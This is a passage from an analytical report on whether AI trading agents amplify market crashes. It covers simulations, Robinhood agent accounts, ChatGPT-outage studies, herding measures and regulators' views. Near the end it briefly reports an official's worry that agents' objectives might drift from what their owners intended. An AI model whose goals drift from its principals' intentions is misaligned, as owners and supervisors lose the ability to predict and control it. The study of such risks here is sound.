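The simulated stock is worth $100, and ordinary traders buy below that price and sell above it. As in 2010, trades move the price further when volatility is high. Each agent starts with 300 shares, decides once every four minutes and usually sells everything in one order. Without agents, a large sale by an outside investor lowers the price by 9.2% before it recovers. The price falls by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and by 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents. Luna agents don't react to prices, so with them the fall stays at 9.2%.

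If the formula for the total fall applied exactly, the DeepSeek result would correspond to a loop gain of about 0.47. The gain isn't really constant in this market, and a smaller sale that lowers the price by 2.6% without agents lowers it by 6.7% with the same 400 agents, which is proportionally a larger effect. Changing the conditions also makes a big difference:

| Market during the large outside sale | Deepest price fall |
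|---|---|
| No AI agents | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 17.3% |
| The same agents, deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| The same agents, each selling in four steps | 11.2% |
| 400 agents divided among the three models | 12.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, with the exchange's trading pause | 12.9% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, with hard loss limits | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, with an automatic freeze on orders | 9.2% |

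Faster agents make the crash worse because they sell again before ordinary buyers have absorbed the previous sales. The exchange's trading pause, modelled on the US rule for individual large stocks, helps only partly because agents' orders wait during the pause and go through afterwards.

The last two remedies work outside the language model. A hard limit stops an agent from trading once its loss exceeds 3% of a full position, and the automatic freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall. Both break the feedback loop by stopping agents that would otherwise have sold as the price fell.

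The outcome depends heavily on what a limit does when an agent reaches it. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss at the same 3% level, which sold the agent's shares instead of halting the agent. In 400 of 450 simulations, the price fell by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past 3%, and their sales pushed more agents past it. A rule that protects a single investor can therefore raise the loop gain above 1 when hundreds of agents follow it.

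Hard limits are less effective when agents sell for a reason other than the price. When the agents received a false report of bad news about the company, most sold within four minutes, and 400 agents lowered the price by about 9.6%, whichever of the three models they ran on. The limits reduced the fall to 3.6%, but the price still fell because many agents sold before they had lost any money. The freeze reduced the fall to 1.1%. The exchange's pause never started, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and that average was falling too.

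Using several models reduced the crash in this simulation but not in Kohli's. The two results may be compatible. Wang and Saxena let the model decide whether to sell after a fall, and one of their three models doesn't sell, so including it reduces the loop gain. In Kohli's simulation, the same risk rules apply whichever provider the client uses. A mix of providers should therefore help when the language model makes the decision, but not when all the agents follow the same automatic rule.

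The simulated stock is thinly traded, and selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%. In a deeper market, the same number of agents would lower the price less. The agents' behaviour is also based on only nine answers for each kind of market situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the crash with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%, so this source of error is fairly small, though a different prompt could change the result more.

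Halting agents looks especially good here because the stock is always worth $100 and the price soon recovers. Wang and Saxena also tested a lasting 8% fall in the stock's value. Investors whose agents kept selling still ended up worse off than those who held on, because the sales pushed the price below the new value. But if a company's value declined for months, a halted agent would keep its client invested throughout, so someone would have to decide when the agent may trade again.

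### Trend-following and bubbles

How strongly agents react to prices depends partly on their instructions. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, simulated a stock market with GPT-4o agents and found that they followed their assigned strategy even when it lost money. An agent told to follow trends might therefore keep selling into a crash. Wang and Saxena gave agents five different investor personalities, including a trend-follower. The Luna agents, which had previously ignored price changes, then deepened the 9.2% crash to 12.7%.

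Lopez-Lira's market also corrected low prices more easily than high ones. Eight agents traded a share worth $28 for 15 rounds. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28, but when it started at $56, it stayed far above $28. Two of the agents had instructions to be optimistic, which may explain part of the difference. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that prices typically stayed near the true value when language models traded in a type of experiment in which human traders have often produced bubbles. So overpricing isn't a general feature of markets with these agents. Lopez-Lira has since added borrowing and forced sales to the simulation, which researchers could use to study a crisis like the one in August 2007.

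The agents discussed so far react to price falls without considering how others will react. More capable agents might anticipate that falling prices will lead others to sell, which will push prices down further. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI makes crises faster and more severe partly because each institution has more reason to act in a certain way when others do the same. If an agent expects others to sell, it can avoid part of the loss by selling first. Better reasoning could therefore start the selling earlier, even if no agent wants a crash.

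Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji propose a rival mechanism in which AI speculators deliberately exploit price feedback. In simulations that Goldstein (2026) describes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, trading algorithms that can plan ahead learn to respond to good news by pushing the price above the asset's true value. Trend-followers then buy, and the algorithms profit by selling as the price comes back down. The algorithms coordinate this without communicating. Dou (2026) reports in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that they learn such strategies when feedback trading is strong, and that they can also push prices too low. The basic idea predates AI trading. In a 1990 theory described in *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008), rational speculators buy because they expect trend-followers to buy after them. If Dou and Goldstein are right, making AI agents less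 alike would not be enough to prevent this behavior, because the profit comes from other traders' reactions to the price. But their algorithms learn by trial and error and are not language models. Anand and colleagues found that trial-and-error learners and language models behaved differently when deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund, so language-model agents might not learn the same strategy.

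## Evidence from live markets

How much these mechanisms matter today depends on how much money AI agents control. That amount is still small, although many more people ask a language model for advice and then place the orders themselves.

### How much AI agents trade

The clearest public figures come from Robinhood, a US brokerage popular with small investors. In late May 2026 it began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account. At first the agents could trade only shares, according to Robinhood (2026). The Information reported that the agents could trade without a person approving each order, and that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. Wang and Saxena report more than 150,000 by September, about one for every 185 Robinhood customers.

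These accounts hold little money. On the company's earnings call in late October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that they held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. That was about 0.06% of the almost $400 billion that Robinhood's customers held in total. The average agentic account had less than $2,000.

Agents' share of trading could be larger, because they may trade more often than people. Robinhood (2026) reported that its customers traded $315 billion of shares in May, equal to 84% of all the assets on the platform. If agents traded at the same rate, they would account for about $210 million a month, or less than 0.1% of the total. If they traded the full value of their accounts every day, they would account for about $5 billion a month, or 1.6%. Robinhood's customers are only a small part of the US stock market,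 so even the higher figure is far too low for these agents to cause a market-wide crash.

A relatively small amount of money can move the price of a single small stock. The 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation together held only $12 million of shares, equal to about 5% of the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts. Their sales after a false report lowered the price by almost 10%. Human investors have reacted to false news in the same way. In 2000, a fake press release reduced Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. When Wang and Saxena showed that press release to three language models, all three sold their whole position.

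The agents may also be getting more alike. Robinhood's customers originally had to bring an outside tool such as Claude Code or Codex, but Tenev said they can now use an agent inside the app. People who bring their own agents can choose the model and write the instructions, while users of a built-in agent share at least its product design. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro among the other platforms with related services, and reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced its own in June.

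Professional trading firms control far more money, but Breeden said in June that they mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly. Research can still affect trades if several firms' models misread the same report and people act on the result.

### What happens when ChatGPT stops working

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 40% of retail investors (people who trade their own money) said they used generative AI for investment decisions. ChatGPT received 77% of the traffic to the 60 largest generative AI tools in April 2025. If ChatGPT gives many people similar answers, their trades could become correlated even though a human makes each decision.

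*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) shows that trading volume falls during unexpected ChatGPT outages. These outages affect all users at once and have causes unrelated to the stock market, which makes them a useful test of ChatGPT's effect on trading. According to Singapore Management University, the fall did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, so ChatGPT was probably not placing the orders. The fall was larger for companies that had published news that day, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news.

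He used the same method to test whether investors also trade more alike when ChatGPT is working. The study covers 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting 101 minutes on average. For each outage, He compared each stock's trading in every five-minute interval with its trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. The final sample contains 1.56 million of these intervals for 2,340 stocks that retail investors trade actively. The trading records don't identify the investors, so He identified retail orders by the small price improvements that brokers' trading partners usually give them.

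| Measure | During ChatGPT outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | 5.6% lower |
| Price impact | 15% lower |
| Gap between buying and selling prices (effective spread) | 4.4% lower |
| Overall volatility | 9.0% lower |
| Firm-specific volatility | 12.1% lower |
| Industry-level volatility | 20.6% lower |
| Market-level volatility | 27.5% lower |
| Share of return variation explained by one market-wide movement | 11.4%, compared with 17.0% normally |
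| Size of retail order imbalance | No significant change |

He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer" that turns many separate mistakes into a shared one. Shared mistakes can move many stocks together, which would explain why market-level volatility fell more than firm-specific volatility. He calls the effect herding but distinguishes it from imitation; in this report's terms, it is a common response.

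Retail investors tend to buy stocks that have fallen overnight and sell those that have risen, which steadies prices. The study also found that this tendency was several times stronger during ChatGPT outages. If ChatGPT discourages people from buying after a fall, it raises the loop gain, because fewer buyers offset the automatic selling.

However, the most direct measure of one-sided trading, the gap between retail purchases and sales, showed no statistically significant change during ChatGPT outages. The gap should have narrowed if ChatGPT had been pushing investors to the same side of the market, but the estimate is that it widened slightly. The evidence for herding in He's paper is instead that the imbalance fluctuated less from one interval to the next when ChatGPT was working. This is a strange sign of herding, since correlated traders normally make the total imbalance fluctuate more.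 A steady shared opinion could produce it, but so could chance, because random variation averages out less when there are fewer trades. Retail trades fell by 6.3% during outages, which alone would make the imbalance fluctuate about 3% more as a share of trading.

It's also hard to see how a 5.6% drop in retail trading could remove more than a quarter of market-level volatility. All the stocks share the same market-wide movements, so for this measure the 1.56 million observations amount to little more than 21 comparisons, and a few unusual days could change the result a lot. One outage, on 20 March 2023, accounts for almost a tenth of the outage time. Its comparison days come from the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when markets were unusually turbulent, so prices would probably have been calmer on 20 March even if ChatGPT had been working.

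The fall in retail trading remained after he excluded days with company news, days with major economic announcements, and outages shorter than 30 minutes. He also repeated the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier, which should have shown no effect. Retail trading again appeared to fall, though not significantly, which makes the evidence for a real effect somewhat less convincing. The test statistics for the false dates were −1.3 for volume and −1.6 for the number of trades, compared with −2.3 and −2.4 for the real outages. Values beyond about −2 count as significant.

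*Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2022), which examined brokerage outages that predate ChatGPT, suggests another explanation for what He found. When Robinhood went down, order imbalances shrank, liquidity improved and volatility fell in stocks popular with retail investors. Outages at traditional brokerages had the opposite effects. Part of the effect He found may therefore come from inexperienced investors trading less, rather than from the remaining investors trading less alike.

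He also argues that the shared trades are overreactions. Normally, heavy retail selling predicts further price falls over the next few minutes and a recovery over the next few days. Both patterns were weaker during ChatGPT outages, which would fit with ChatGPT encouraging the excessive selling. But most of these differences are significant only at the 10% level, and purchases showed no similar short-term pattern. The result is more convincing for companies with little recent news, where outages made the most difference. He suggests that ChatGPT gives more uniform answers about these companies because it has less material to draw on.

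Other research is mixed. Ecker and colleagues analysed queries to a major AI provider and found that the overall tone of its answers about a stock was correlated with the stock's return on the same day. The answers may move prices, but good news would also make the answers more positive and raise prices. Ecker and colleagues also found that AI use was associated with better-informed trading, and Cheng and colleagues found that it made prices more informative in the long run. In a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile during the ban. ChatGPT may therefore help people diversify, regardless of how it affects their trades over five-minute periods.

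The outage studies are good evidence that people use ChatGPT when they trade, but weak evidence that it makes them trade alike. One study lacked data on investors' accounts and their conversations with ChatGPT, so it can't show that the people who asked ChatGPT were the ones trading together. Some investors may also have switched to a competing chatbot during outages, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. In 2023 and 2024, people still decided whether to follow ChatGPT's advice. An autonomous agent trades without that human decision, so its trades might follow the model's output more closely.

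### Measuring herding in trading records

With records of individual accounts, researchers could measure agreement directly. The standard tool is the Lakonishok-Shleifer-Vishny measure, named after the three economists who introduced it in 1992. For a given stock and period, it is

H = |p − p̄| − A

where p is the share of traders in that stock who are buying, p̄ is the average share of buyers across all stocks in the same period, and A is the average gap between the two that chance alone would produce. If traders decide independently, H averages zero.

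Suppose ten agents trade a stock and eight of them buy, while purchases and sales are evenly balanced across all stocks. The gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If each agent independently chose at random, with equal chances of buying and selling, the gap would average 0.123. H is the difference, about 0.18, so the share of agents on one side is 18 percentage points further from the average than chance would predict. A single stock can easily have an H this high by chance, so researchers average H over many stocks and periods. In the original study of US pension funds, the average was only about 0.03.

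The herding measure H is calculated only from trades, so it can't distinguish traders who imitate each other from traders who independently make the same choice. In the October 2026 experiment by Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, all ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in the isolated group bought shares in TSMC, although none could see what the others were doing. If half of all trades had been purchases, H for TSMC would have been 0.38.

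It also misses selling that affects all stocks at once, which matters most in a market-wide crash. Suppose a price fall triggers risk rules and 90% of the agents trading each stock sell. Buyers then make up 10% of agents in each stock and 10% on average across stocks, so H is close to zero. Yet excess demand, not counting the dealers who buy the shares, would be −80% of all orders. The measure is better suited to detecting crowding into particular stocks, like that of the quantitative funds in 2007, than selling across the market, as in 1987.

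To find out why agents agreed, an investigator would need to know what each one had read. Existing audit trails show who placed an order and when, but Ren and colleagues point out that they no longer show why, because a language model's reasons aren't written in its code. Their survey lists ten kinds of records that a reviewer might need, including the time-stamped inputs to each decision, messages from other agents, the exact model version and a rerun of the decision with identical inputs. With these, an investigator could rerun a decision to sell without the other agents' messages and see whether the agent still sold. This would take many reruns, since agents don't always repeat their decisions. None of the studies in the survey records everything needed to reconstruct even one decision.

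Public contests in which language models trade real or paper money can show whether different models choose similar positions. If each model has only one account, though, a contest can't show how closely thousands of copies of one model would agree. Agents may also seem more alike than they are if they all make money in a rising market.

Live trading still has a major advantage over tests on past prices because the models can't have been trained on what happened next. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which the risk-adjusted returns of language-model traders fell by 51–62% once the test moved past the end of their training data. Overlapping training data could also exaggerate agreement. If every model was trained on data showing that a certain stock soared in 2024, they may all buy it in a test that uses 2023 prices, and this agreement would disappear in a live market.

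### What officials are worried about

Breeden warns about agents that respond alike to the same triggers. Her concern is mainly common response, but it also includes price feedback if the trigger is a price fall. She adds that the agents' objectives might drift from what their owners intended, which could make their reactions harder to predict.

In Project Logos, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are working on simulations of markets with language-model agents to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden says the project can also test possible safeguards, such as giving agents goals that include financial stability, or a market-wide switch that limits or stops trading when faulty models cause a crash. The Bank of England already runs exercises in which financial firms respond to a crisis over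 several rounds as they learn what the others have done. That format can capture imitation and feedback, but a simulation would need to vary the agents' models and news separately to identify a common response.

Wang and Saxena report that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee raised similar concerns in June 2026, in 13 questions to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The questions covered "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at brokerages.

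Some Federal Reserve research is more reassuring. In a conference presentation on the Fed's experiment, Lee (2026) noted that AI adoption is still early and that its effects on the wider economy have yet to appear. Lee also argued that AI traders could reduce the danger of herding. This doesn't really contradict Breeden, whose main concern is common response.

Current rules mostly concern individual firms. The European Union requires investment firms to test their trading algorithms and monitor them in real time, and its markets regulator holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others. In the United States, new guidance on managing the risks of financial models took effect in April 2026, but Ren and colleagues note that it excludes generative and agentic AI. Even a firm that follows all these rules can't easily tell how many of its competitors' agents would sell at the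 same moment as its own. Finding out would require data from many firms, and Breeden argues that supervisors need to be able to observe and contain the behaviour of the whole system.
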